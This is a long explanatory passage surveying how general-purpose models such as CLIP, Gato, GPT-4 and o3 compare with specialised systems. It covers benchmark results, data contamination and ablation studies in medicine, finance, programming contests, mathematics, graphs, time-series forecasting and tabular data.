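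Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on more than 30 datasets. It classified 76.2% of ImageNet photographs correctly, about as many as the original ResNet-50, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled photographs that ResNet-50 was trained on. It also beat a classifier trained on ResNet-50's frozen features on 16 of 27 datasets. That classifier was a modest baseline by 2021, when the best ImageNet model reached 88.4%. Radford and colleagues estimated that CLIP would need about 1,000 times more computation to match the best specialised models overall.

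CLIP did badly at classifying satellite pictures, detecting tumours in lymph nodes, recognising traffic signs and counting objects, and its estimates of the distance to the nearest car could be close to random. Its most surprising failure was on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that researchers had used for decades as an easy first exercise. CLIP could read printed text well, but it got only 88% of these digits right, fewer than a very simple classifier trained directly on the pixels. The researchers searched its training pictures and found almost none that looked like MNIST digits.

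### Gato and its 604 tasks

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) introduced Gato, a network with 1.2 billion weights trained like a language model to predict the next word or action. The researchers turned all the data into one long sequence of tokens, splitting text into pieces of words, pictures into small squares, and the movements of a robot's joints into 1,024 levels. The same weights could write a caption, press the buttons of an Atari game or stack blocks with a real robot arm.

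Gato scored more than halfway from random play to expert level on more than 450 of its 604 tasks. The experts were mostly specialised networks whose recorded play also supplied the training examples, so Gato depended on the systems it might replace. The specialised Atari networks still beat it. Gato reached the average human score on 23 Atari games, while a network of the same size and design, trained only on Atari, reached it on 44. Reed and colleagues kept Gato small enough to control a robot in real time and expected a larger version to close some of the gap.

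Prompts were less useful for Gato than for GPT-3. A prompt usually held a recording of the desired task, which indicated which of its trained tasks Gato should perform. For a new task, a useful demonstration was too long for the 1,024 tokens that Gato could take in, so the researchers had to fine-tune it. In its earlier training, Gato had only stacked red blocks on blue ones. After fine-tuning on 500 demonstrations of stacking a blue block on a green one, the robot succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a network trained from scratch. But for the Atari game Boxing, which the researchers had left out of the training data, a network that started from random weights did better than any pretrained one. The researchers suspected that the game looked too different from everything else.

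One senior figure at DeepMind said that "the game is over" in the search for general intelligence. Scientific American's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think* replied that Gato rarely did as well as other systems of the time, and that one of its captions described a batter and a catcher in a photograph that showed only a baseball pitcher. The criticism of its scores was fair, but Gato showed that one set of weights could hold hundreds of skills, whereas DQN had needed 49 networks for 49 games.

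### Was CLIP less brittle, or just trained on more?

CLIP did much better than ImageNet classifiers on unusual pictures. Radford and colleagues compared them on seven collections that included sketches, odd viewpoints and video frames. CLIP's accuracy fell by up to 75% less than that of a classifier equally accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Training just a new output layer on ImageNet weakened this advantage. It raised CLIP's accuracy there by 9.2 points, to 85.4%, but slightly lowered its average accuracy on the seven collections.

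*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) varied one factor at a time to find the cause of CLIP's robustness. Robustness depended on which distribution the training pictures came from. The number of pictures, the use of captions and the matching loss made little or no difference.

One possible reason is that CLIP's training data included the test pictures. Radford and colleagues checked 35 datasets and found that typically about 2% of the pictures also appeared in the training data, which raised the score by at most 0.6 points on any dataset. Near matches could still have helped. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues tested this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), using LAION, a public collection of captioned web pictures, and a set of ImageNet sketches. They started with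 about 200 million training pictures and removed the 8.3 million that resembled a test sketch more closely than anything in ImageNet does. A CLIP model trained on the rest classified 44.8% of the sketches correctly, down from 50.2%. A network trained on ImageNet alone, with the same accuracy on photographs, would be expected to get about 14%. So close matches explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

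But removing look-alikes still leaves millions of other drawings. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, found that drawings, paintings and similar pictures ("renditions") made up at least 6.4% of one such pruned collection. They labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand, trained classifiers to tell photographs from renditions, and assembled a training set of about 57 million pictures, almost all photographs. They then trained CLIP models on this set and on others of the same size, and tested the models on collections from which they had removed misplaced pictures.

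| Training pictures (57 million in each case) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When CLIP was trained without renditions, it lost more than half its accuracy on them and was about as brittle as an ImageNet classifier. The loss was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million pictures, so more photographs alone are unlikely to fix it. The models were small by the field's standards, and the experiment covers only one kind of shift.

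Together, the two experiments show that CLIP doesn't need a training picture that closely resembles the test sketch, but does need plenty of pictures in that general style. It does generalise, but within a training distribution much wider than ImageNet's. Photographs also helped a little, as models trained on more of them needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. This may also explain the smaller drop on sketches that Ramachandran's team measured for GPT-4o, but OpenAI hasn't published the model's training data, so outside researchers can't run the equivalent test.

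Radford and colleagues had reached much the same view from CLIP's results on handwritten digits. They wrote that CLIP "does little to address the underlying problem of brittle generalization" and called it naive to assume that a large enough dataset would cover everything. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) reports that accuracy on a concept rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training examples. If going from 100 pictures of a bird species to 1,000 adds five percentage points, adding another five takes 10,000 pictures in total. Rare species therefore remain hard to recognise even with an enormous dataset.

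Later tests have not found a simple way to make these models robust to difficult pictures. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared CLIP with two similar models on noisy and distorted pictures from six fields. CLIP was the most robust on average, but in medical diagnosis and factory inspection another model, SigLIP, did better on a measure of relative losses. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) found that versions of CLIP hardened against adversarial examples mostly did worse than plain CLIP on naturally difficult pictures.

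### Familiar problems in unusual versions

Language models have an equivalent of the missing drawings. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, reasoned that a network trained to predict internet text should do better on common tasks and common answers, even when frequency has no bearing on which answer is correct. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven simple tasks. One was a shift cipher, in which the model decodes a message by moving each letter a fixed number of places back in the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in internet text than a shift of 12, but the two are equally easy for a person to decode by hand.

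| Task for GPT-4 | Easier condition | Accuracy | Harder condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher | Answer is a likely sentence | 51% | Answer is an unlikely word sequence | 13% |
| Reverse the order of words | Answer is a likely sentence | 97% | Answer is an unlikely word sequence | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin, a children's word game | Usual rules | 42% | Rare variant of the rules | 23% |
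| Encode with a shift of 13 | Input is a likely sentence | 21% | Input is an unlikely word sequence | 11% |

GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. Given the same sentence with a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but failed when it had to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

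A network decoding a cipher can choose a common word over the correct, rarer one. Suppose the cipher text supports the rare word nine times as strongly as the common one, but the common word is 20 times as frequent in ordinary text. If the network multiplies the two ratios, the odds are 20 to 9 in favour of the wrong word. Reading the cipher more reliably would prevent this error, because strong enough evidence outweighs any difference in frequency.

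*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) applied a similar idea to school mathematics. It turned word problems from a popular test into templates, so that the names and numbers could change while the reasoning stayed the same. Models became less accurate when only the numbers changed. Their accuracy fell much more when the problem contained an extra remark that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer.

These tests mostly used models that answered at once or after a few short steps. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes chain-of-thought prompting, which leads a model to write out intermediate steps before answering. For a cipher, this replaces one difficult prediction with many easy ones, such as which letter comes 12 places before Q. Reasoning models get further training to write long solutions of this kind. The *Embers* team tested an early one, OpenAI's o1, in 2024. It did much better than earlier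 models, especially on rare versions of common tasks. It was still more accurate, and needed fewer steps, when the task or the answer was common.

The GPT-4 figures therefore don't describe the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026, and o1's results are too old to show whether frequency still affects these models. Measuring this effect requires tasks on which a model makes some mistakes. A perfect score on short ciphers would show only that the old test had become too easy, and frequency might still matter on longer or less familiar problems.

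### What prompting changed

Trying a new task takes less work with these models than with a single-task network. To sort scans into five kinds of tissue, a CLIP user only has to write five captions. The result may be poor, as it was for tumours, but the user finds out in minutes. A prompt can also combine skills that no one thought to train together.

Prompted models still got their skills from huge numbers of examples. At one picture per second, CLIP's training would have taken 405 years. People need far fewer examples. Radford and colleagues asked five volunteers to sort photographs of cats and dogs into 37 breeds. The volunteers were right 54% of the time without examples and 76% after seeing one picture of each breed. CLIP scored 93.5% with no examples. But on other datasets, when the researchers trained a new output layer for CLIP on a few labelled pictures per category, it typically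 did worse than with no labelled pictures. GPT-3, by contrast, usually did better with examples in its prompt.

Both kinds of network work best on inputs that resemble many of their training examples. The developers of a single-task network usually know what data it was trained on, and a hospital can see that its scans come from a different machine than the training scans did. A prompted model's training data are too large for anyone to read and often secret, so its users can't easily tell which requests are unusual. Radford's team could explain the failure on handwritten digits only because it could search all 400 million training pictures.

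## Where general models have overtaken specialised ones, from 2023

In 2023, general-purpose language models began to beat systems that companies had built or tuned for a single field. The clearest cases involve text, code and mathematics. Few are controlled comparisons, because the general model was usually also newer and larger, and it may have seen the test questions during training.

### BloombergGPT against GPT-4

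Bloomberg, the financial data company, announced its own language model in March 2023. *BloombergGPT* (2023) reports that the model has about 50 billion weights and was trained on 569 billion tokens of financial and general text. The model did better on financial tasks than the open general models of the time.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month. In *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, Li, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested it on the same public tasks, with as many examples in the prompt as BloombergGPT had received. They also listed the best small models trained for each task. Most of the scores are F1 = 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of a model's labels that are correct and R is the share of the correct labels that it finds. The last row gives accuracy.

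| Task | GPT-4 | BloombergGPT | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone of financial news | 86 | 51 | 84 |
| Tone of news and posts about a particular company or topic | 88.1 | 75.1 | 87.1 |
| Price news in headlines | 86.0 | 82.2 | 95.4 |
| Names of people, places and organisations in financial agreements | 56.7 | 60.8 | 82.7 |
| Calculations from a financial report, in conversation | 76.5 | 43.4 | 61.2 |

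GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five tasks, by the widest margins on calculations and judging the tone of news. GPT-NeoX, a general model with only 20 billion weights, scored 61.0 on finding names, so financial training gave no visible advantage there either. The small models did much better on headlines and names. But the one that did well on names depended heavily on its training text. The same kind of program scored 17.2 when researchers trained it on general text instead of financial agreements.

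OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, so it cannot be compared with other models at equal size. Among the older models, BLOOM, a general model with 176 billion weights, scored 36.3 on the calculations, lower than BloombergGPT, which has less than a third as many weights. Financial training therefore did help against general models of the same generation. The official test answers for the calculation task are secret, so Li and colleagues used a development set whose answers anyone can download. GPT-4's training data may have included those answers, which could have raised its score.

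*Evaluation and Benchmarking Suite for Financial Large Language Models and Agents* (2026) still cites BloombergGPT as proof that domain-specific models work better in finance. BloombergGPT's comparison with older models supported that conclusion, but GPT-4 had already made it out of date.

### Medical examinations

Google built Med-PaLM 2 by fine-tuning its general model PaLM 2 on medical questions. Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. GPT-4 scored 81.4% with five fixed examples in its prompt. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports that Medprompt, a method developed mostly by Microsoft researchers, raised GPT-4's score to 90.2% without changing its weights.

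Medprompt starts with the test's training questions. GPT-4 writes a step-by-step solution to each, and the software discards every solution that ends in a wrong answer. For each new question, the software puts the five most similar training questions and their solutions in the prompt. GPT-4 then answers five times, with the options in a different order each time, and the software takes the most frequent answer. The written reasoning added 3.4 percentage points to the score, and the choice of examples and the shuffled options added 2.2 each. In a simpler version of the test, GPT-4 scored 86.9% with its own solutions as examples and 83.8% with solutions that clinicians had written for Google.

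Extra computation doesn't explain GPT-4's win over Med-PaLM 2, which used as many as 44 model runs per question. GPT-4 also had help from medical examples, which were included in its prompt, whereas Google had fine-tuned Med-PaLM 2 on such examples. The result shows that a strong general model can make good use of specialist data without fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that the model can do without the data.

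Nori and colleagues claim the best results with GPT-4 on all nine medical tests they tried, but one was a tie, and another was 82.0% against 81.8% on 500 questions, a difference of a single question. They held back a fifth of the questions until the end, and GPT-4 did slightly better on these than on the rest, so they had not fitted their method to the questions they could see. The questions may still have been in GPT-4's pretraining data. The researchers searched for signs of memorisation and found none, but they say such a search can't settle the matter.

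*LiveMedBench* (2026) reduces that worry because it is designed to keep test questions out of training data. It compared 38 models on a much harder test, and GPT-5.2 scored well ahead of the best medical model, though it reached only 39.2%. The gap may partly reflect model size. MedGemma, a medical model from Google with 27 billion weights, scored 5.9%, close to the 6.4% of Google's general Gemini 2.5 Flash. In *PsychiatryBench*, MedGemma averaged 78.5% and the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 80.2%.

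Medical models usually outperform general models of the same size. *Large Language Models in the Clinic* (2024) found that medical models beat general LLaMA-2 models of the same size on every reasoning test, while GPT-4 beat them all. *HealMed* (2026) tested models on a set of medical questions in several languages. HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model, scored 61.3%, 14 points more than Qwen2.5-72B, the general model it is based on. Claude Sonnet 5, a general model from Anthropic, scored over 71%.

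Small specialised models are still better at attaching fixed labels to text. In *Large Language Models in the Clinic*, GPT-4 reached an F1 of 71.3 at finding disease names, against 90.0 for the best specialised system. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* describes a model with only 0.1 billion weights, trained on one hospital's records to sort patients' requests. It beat a general and a medical language model, each prompted without examples. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison was unequal, because only the small model had been trained on how that hospital sorts its requests. But a hospital that has the records can train such a model, and general medical knowledge doesn't include the hospital's administrative rules.

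### Translation

Translation software was among the first commercial uses of specialised networks. WMT, a yearly conference, runs a machine translation contest in which professional annotators mark errors in the translations. *The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet*, the contest's 2024 report, placed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had not built for translation, among the best systems in most of the language pairs. In 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the best in most pairs.

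The ranking in the 2025 contest also depended on the scoring method. On automatic scores, a translation model from the Chinese company Tencent came first for nearly every language pair, but human annotators more often preferred Gemini. Many entrants use automatic scores to train their systems or to choose among candidate translations, so those scores are a poor measure of the result. Some specialised systems were by then built on general models. Unbabel's Tower, a leading entry in 2024, was a Llama model that the company had tuned for translation.

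### Programming contests

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares o1-ioi, a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 that the company prepared for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), with o3, a later and more general OpenAI model. IOI contestants have ten hours to write programs for six problems, each divided into subtasks that earn points.

To make o1-ioi, engineers gave o1 further reinforcement learning on hard programming problems and then built a procedure for choosing its answers:

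1. They split each problem into its subtasks, and the model wrote 10,000 programs for each one.
2. The model also wrote 256 test inputs per subtask. Software ran the programs on these and grouped those that gave identical outputs.
3. A scoring formula ranked the groups. The engineers had tuned it on problems from earlier contests.
4. The system submitted up to 50 programs per problem, starting with the hardest subtasks.

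OpenAI gave o3 the original problem statement and had it write about 1,000 programs per problem. OpenAI then submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation, using no other selection rule.

| System | Submissions per problem | Points out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi, programs chosen at random | 50 | 156 |
| o1-ioi, hand-built selection | 50 | 213 |
| o1-ioi, no selection | 10,000 | 362 |
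| o3, simple selection | 50 | 396 |

A gold medal required about 360 points. The third row shows that o1-ioi could often write a good program but couldn't identify it among its attempts. During training, o3 learned to check a program by writing a second, slow but simple one for the same problem and comparing their outputs on small inputs. This check does part of what the engineers' grouping step did.

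On Codeforces, a website for programming contests, o1 had a rating of 1673. Extra training on code raised this to 1807, and adding the full selection procedure raised it to 2214. The next general model, o3, reached 2724 without the procedure.

The two systems did not compete under equal conditions. OpenAI entered o1-ioi in the live contest and tested o3 afterwards, though it reports that o3's training data ended before the contest and that a search found no copies of the problems. More importantly, o3 had received more reinforcement learning. The experiment shows that training can replace hand-built selection, but not that it cost less to get the same result that way.

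Developers with weaker models still use such procedures. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, reached gold-medal level on the 2025 IOI problems with gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download. Their software generates many programs, groups them by behaviour, ranks the groups and submits programs from each in turn, much as OpenAI's did. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) adds fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on contest problems.

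### Olympiad mathematics

At the start of 2024, specialised systems were far ahead of general models in olympiad mathematics. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from past olympiads, while GPT-4 solved none. AlphaGeometry combined a small language model, trained on millions of computer-generated proofs, with a program that derives new facts from geometric rules. That July, its successor AlphaGeometry 2 and another DeepMind system, AlphaProof, together solved four of the six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Their 28 points out of 42 would have earned a silver medal, one point short of gold. AlphaProof used AlphaZero's learning method to search for proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants get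 two sessions of four and a half hours.

In July 2025, a version of Google's Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal. Both were language models that read the problems in ordinary English and wrote their proofs within the contest's time limit. The olympiad's graders marked Google's solutions, while OpenAI hired former medallists to mark its model's proofs.

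The two years had different problems, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Google had also given Gemini a collection of worked solutions and some general advice on olympiad problems. Still, the general models needed neither a formal language nor a human translator. Their proofs were in ordinary language, though, so a competent reader had to check them, whereas a computer can check a proof in Lean.

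By 2026, models available to the public were solving most olympiad-level problems, at least when only the final answer counted. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, includes results on 400 such problems with short answers. GPT-5.2 solved 86.3% and Kimi K2.5, a model with publicly available weights, solved 81.8%.

### Biological sequences

The same report, from March 2026, has an unusually informative comparison in biology, though it comes from the developer of the winning model, Intern-S1-Pro. This is a general model with a trillion weights and much additional training in science. The developer compared it with Biology-Instruction, a specialised model, on 21 tasks involving DNA, RNA and proteins. Both models had learned from the same underlying biological data, which the developer had reworded into more fluent text for Intern-S1-Pro.

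The general model averaged 52.45 and the specialist 39.24. The specialist scored higher on four tasks, including identifying RNA families, where it scored 63.1 to the general model's 34.5. Two protein tasks account for almost half of the total difference. On one of these, predicting how brightly a protein glows, the general model scored 78.1 and the specialist 2.6, so the specialist had barely learned the task.

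On the same biology tasks, GPT-5.2 scored 10.2 and Gemini 3 Pro 12.0. Both did better than Intern-S1-Pro on the report's mathematics and programming tests, so weak reasoning probably didn't cause their poor biology results. Apparently a model needs the specialist data to do these tasks at all, and a larger, broader model uses that data better. The developers changed the model's size, its other training and the wording of the data at the same time, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

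### Why the general models gained

Size and pretraining explain part of the trend. A medical or financial company can rarely afford to train a model as large as those of OpenAI or Google, but its specialised model often outperforms a general one of the same size. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that most medical models did worse than several general ones, but warns against concluding that medical fine-tuning doesn't work. The models also differed in age, design and amount of training.

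Further training on specialist text can also make a model worse at predicting text from that field, as in earlier work cited by *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026). It can reduce general ability too, but the loss may be small. According to *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, MedGemma did only slightly worse on general tests than the Gemma 3 models of the same size.

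Reasoning skill seems to carry over between fields. Medprompt raised GPT-4's scores by an average of 7.1 points on medical tests and 7.3 points on eight other examinations, in subjects such as law, accounting and electrical engineering. In the financial tests of Li and colleagues, GPT-4 answered 68.8% of one set of calculation questions correctly, about the same as the specialised FinQANet, and 78.0% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. On the HealMed questions, the general model Qwen3-32B went from 37.8% to 58.1% when it reasoned before answering, with no extra medical training. HuatuoGPT-o1 also learned to reason before it answers, so part of its 14-point gain over Qwen2.5-72B may have little to do with medicine.

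General models also improve quickly. If tuning adds 6 points to a model's score on a test, and new general models gain one point a month, the tuned model loses its lead after six months unless its owner tunes a newer model. The models tested in medical research can change within months. In December 2025, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The version published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026 used GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 instead. Another team ran a similar test that same month with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

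### Specialised products built from general models

A company can avoid some of this race by building its product around a general model and replacing the model when a better one appears. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes Doctorina, a system of this kind that interviews patients. In Rezaee's terms this is orchestration, except that the specialised part directs the general one. The paper cites an evaluation in which such systems were modestly more accurate than plain language models but used over ten times as many tokens.

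Defenders of specialised products object that many of the comparisons compare one general model with another. Med-PaLM 2 was a tuned version of PaLM 2, and o1-ioi was a tuned version of o1. In these cases, newer general models overtook older ones with specialist additions, and a company could make the same additions to the newer models.

The dispute over OpenEvidence, a language model trained on medical literature, shows how hard it is to measure the value of such additions. By the company's account, an estimated 40% of US physicians use it. Vishwanath and colleagues found that general models beat both OpenEvidence and a rival product, UpToDate Expert AI. According to Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, reviewers objected that the general models might have trained on the answers to the public test questions, so the researchers added 100 questions based on real queries from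 physicians and had 12 physicians rate the answers. The general models won again. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, complaining of leaked test data and saying that the researchers had asked for access to its system for a competing product. The researchers stood by their study and their disclosures.

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, got the opposite result. In their study, 149 physicians compared pairs of answers to 620 real questions without knowing which system had written them. For each system, the researchers calculated

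win difference = (wins − losses) / comparisons

OpenEvidence scored +24.7% on accuracy, Claude Opus 4.8 −1.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro −2.1% and GPT-5.5 −21.1%. Short answers may have lowered GPT-5.5's score, since physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate and GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons. Length can't explain OpenEvidence's lead over Claude and Gemini, whose answers were about as long as its own.

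OpenEvidence ran the survey, and only 149 of the 12,000 physicians it contacted completed it. The source of the questions may matter more. Feng and colleagues took theirs from OpenEvidence, while the physicians' questions in the earlier study came from a hospital's version of ChatGPT. In both studies, the side whose users had supplied the questions won. Physicians may well ask the two tools different kinds of questions. On questions from HealthBench, a public test that OpenAI created, OpenEvidence's lead in accuracy shrank to 14.1%.

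Feng and colleagues gave the general models web search but few clinical instructions, so they compared a finished product with models not adapted to the job. They attribute OpenEvidence's lead to engineering for a particular group of users, and think better prompts might improve the general models' results. Some physicians already use both kinds of system. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a research centre and took part in neither study, told Spichak he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence and uses a general model for difficult cases.

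## Where specialised models keep an advantage

General models have taken over much of the work in text, code and mathematics, but they have had more difficulty with other kinds of data. Rezaee's review of nine kinds, including tables, graphs, time series, images, molecules and proteins, found that general models had not broadly replaced specialised architectures. Some researchers tested language models directly on graphs, time series and raw images, and found each time that the model did not use the structure in the data. Language models did better under narrower conditions, such as tables with only a few labelled rows or mazes written out as symbols. The review's strongest example of replacement is MoLFormer, which learned from 1.1 billion molecules written as strings of letters and beat networks designed for molecular graphs on several tasks.

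A single author screened the papers for the review, and when an independent rater applied the same screening rule, agreement was only moderate, at 0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Of the 186 works, 74 were preprints with no confirmed peer review. The evidence is uneven, with 21 works on graphs and one on code. Many of the tested models are old, among them GPT-2 from 2019 and PaLM from 2022, so a failure in the review may be weak evidence about the models of late 2026, though the reasons for the failures are more durable.

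### Built-in assumptions

Designers of specialised networks often build in a fact about the data so that the network doesn't have to learn it. One such fact concerns graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges, such as atoms joined by bonds. Software has to number the nodes to store them, but the numbering is arbitrary, and renumbering a molecule's atoms doesn't change the molecule.

A graph neural network respects this automatically. Each node v has a list of numbers h_v, and each layer updates it from the lists of its neighbours u:

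h_v′ = f(h_v, Σ h_u)

A graph neural network (GNN) applies the same function f to every node and sums the results, so renumbering the nodes doesn't change its output for the whole graph. If the matrix A records which nodes are connected and the permutation matrix P reorders them, then GNN(PAPᵀ) = GNN(A). Ten nodes can be numbered in 3,628,800 ways, and the network gives the same output for all of them, so it needs to be trained on only one.

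To give a language model a graph, someone has to write it as text, choosing names for the nodes and an order for the edges. The model processes each token according to its position and the tokens before it, so two complete descriptions of the same graph that differ in these choices lead to different computations and may produce different answers. The model has to learn from examples that the order is irrelevant.

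Built-in assumptions also limit specialised models. Herbst, Karbevska and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Serialization*, note that the most common and efficient graph networks can fail at simple tasks such as counting cycles. Like an image classifier, a graph network has a fixed output format.

### The same graph in different words

In *Talk like a Graph*, Fatemi, Halcrow and Perozzi (2023) tested how the wording used to describe a graph affects a language model's answers. They gave PaLM, a Google language model with 62 billion weights, the same graphs in nine text formats and asked six kinds of simple question about them. Accuracy differed between the best and worst formats by 4.8 to 61.8 percentage points, depending on the question and the style of prompt.

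The largest gap came when PaLM was asked how many neighbours a node has. It was right 75.2% of the time when the text numbered the nodes and listed each node's neighbours together, but only 13.4% when the text presented the graph as a social network of named people. These formats differed in both layout and wording, but numbering probably accounts for most of the gap, because a plain list of numbered pairs scored 66.8%. Layout mattered more when PaLM had to name a node's neighbours with no examples in the prompt. It scored 53.8% when the neighbours were grouped and 19.8% with the list of pairs.

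The smallest gap is no sign of stability. It came from counting edges, where no format got PaLM above 15% with that prompt.

Newer and larger models answer more consistently when the same graph is presented in different ways. Herbst and colleagues tested six models on 49 graph tasks while changing the numbering, layout and text format. Answers from OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the largest in the test, changed least. Models that other researchers had fine-tuned on graph problems gave less variable numerical answers after renumbering, but became more sensitive to changes in layout and format.

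In one of their failures, the fine-tuned models relied on a shortcut. The task was to pair nodes from two groups, and in the fine-tuning data the first group always had the numbers 1 to x and the second had the rest. The models' accuracy fell when the researchers shuffled the numbers. A graph network couldn't have learned this shortcut, because the numbering doesn't affect its output.

Engineers can also run the graph through a trained encoder and give the language model the encoder's output instead of text. According to Rezaee, this raised scores on similar questions by up to 73 points. Protein researchers similarly added symbols for a protein's three-dimensional shape to a model that had used only the protein's sequence. In such systems, the specialised part remains as a component of a larger model.

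### Forecasting with the language model removed

A time series is a list of measurements in time order, such as hourly electricity use. By 2024 several teams had built forecasters around language models, reasoning that a network good at sequences of words might also be good at sequences of numbers. These forecasters cut the series into short pieces and convert each piece into a list of numbers, the same length as the list the language model uses to represent a word. The language model processes these lists, and a final layer turns its output into a forecast.

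In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) took three popular forecasting systems built on language models and made three altered versions of each. In one version they removed the language model, and in the other two they replaced it with a single small layer trained from random weights. They kept the rest of each system and its original settings, then compared average errors on 13 datasets using two error measures, which gave 26 comparisons per system.

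Time-LLM lost to at least one of its stripped versions in all 26 comparisons, CALF in 22 and OneFitsAll in 19. These counts favour the stripped versions, because each original faced three of them. Even so, by the published averages, removing Time-LLM's multibillion-weight language model without replacing it improved results in 16 comparisons, made no difference in one and worsened them in nine.

| System, trained on weather data | Weights, original | Training time, original | Weights, language model removed | Training time, removed |
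|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-LLM | 6,642 million | 3,003 minutes | 0.198 million | 1.91 minutes |
| OneFitsAll | 86 million | 152 minutes | 4 million | 16 minutes |
| CALF | 180 million | 12 minutes | 8 million | 2.32 minutes |

Pretraining on text didn't help either. When Tan and colleagues replaced the language model's weights in CALF with random ones and then trained it, the randomised version had the best score in eight cases and the original method in three.

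They also shuffled the input to test whether the language model helped Time-LLM use the order of the data. On one electricity dataset, shuffling increased the error by 51.8% with the language model and by 56.0% without it. Rezaee wrongly cites this experiment as showing that shuffling barely changes the predictions. Order mattered a great deal on this dataset, but the small layers around the language model used it just as well on their own.

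Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*, reply that the earlier tests were too small and used data too familiar to the models. They trained forecasters on 55 datasets at once and tested them on seven unseen ones. In the better of their two designs, the version with a pretrained language model had lower error than versions with random weights or no language model on six of the seven unseen datasets, and on six of ten datasets used in training. On five of the seven unseen datasets, it also beat three general forecasters pretrained only on numbers.

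This limits the earlier finding to small, single-dataset training. But the new experiment still used GPT-2 and also gave it a written description of each dataset, so the study doesn't show what a current model would add. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) calls the evidence mixed and warns that removing the language model while changing other parts tests a different system. *Chronicle* (2026) trains one network on language and time series together from the start, instead of adding numerical data to a language model that has already been trained.

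A model that can read text can account for a planned factory closure before it shows up in the electricity data. The 13 datasets Tan and colleagues used contained no such information, and they didn't claim that language is useless for forecasting.

### A general model for tables

For years the standard method for tabular data was to train a separate set of boosted trees on each table. These are many small decision trees built in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. On small tables, the strongest alternative is TabPFN, a general model that uses no language.

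TabPFN's developers generated millions of artificial tables from random formulas. For each table D, the network saw the labelled rows, then predicted the hidden label y of another row x. Training used the image classifier's loss, except that the predicted probability q also depended on the labelled rows:

loss = −log q(y | x, D)

A user enters the labelled rows of a real table along with the new rows, and the network makes predictions for the new rows without further training. This is in-context learning with rows of numbers instead of sentences. The network was trained on many artificial tables, so it has in effect learned how to learn from a small table.

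Rezaee reports that TabPFN beat boosted trees on small datasets and matched automatically tuned systems while running 230 times faster. Later versions handle up to 10,000 rows. TabPFN's advantage is largest when the new rows come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. In tests on 142 datasets, boosted trees and other methods matched or beat it when the new rows came from a later period or from different groups, such as new customers, as is the case in many business tables.

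Language models are most useful on tables when labels are extremely scarce. Software can write a row as a sentence, such as "age is 52, smoker is yes", and the model may already have learned from other text that smoking raises the risk of a disease. With more labelled rows, boosted trees perform better and need much less computation. Tabula-8B, a language model trained on tables, seemed to beat both boosted trees and TabPFN by 5 to 15 points, but a later study found overlap between its training and test data. A version of the same base model trained to follow instructions, but not on tables, reached 92.2% of Tabula-8B's average accuracy.

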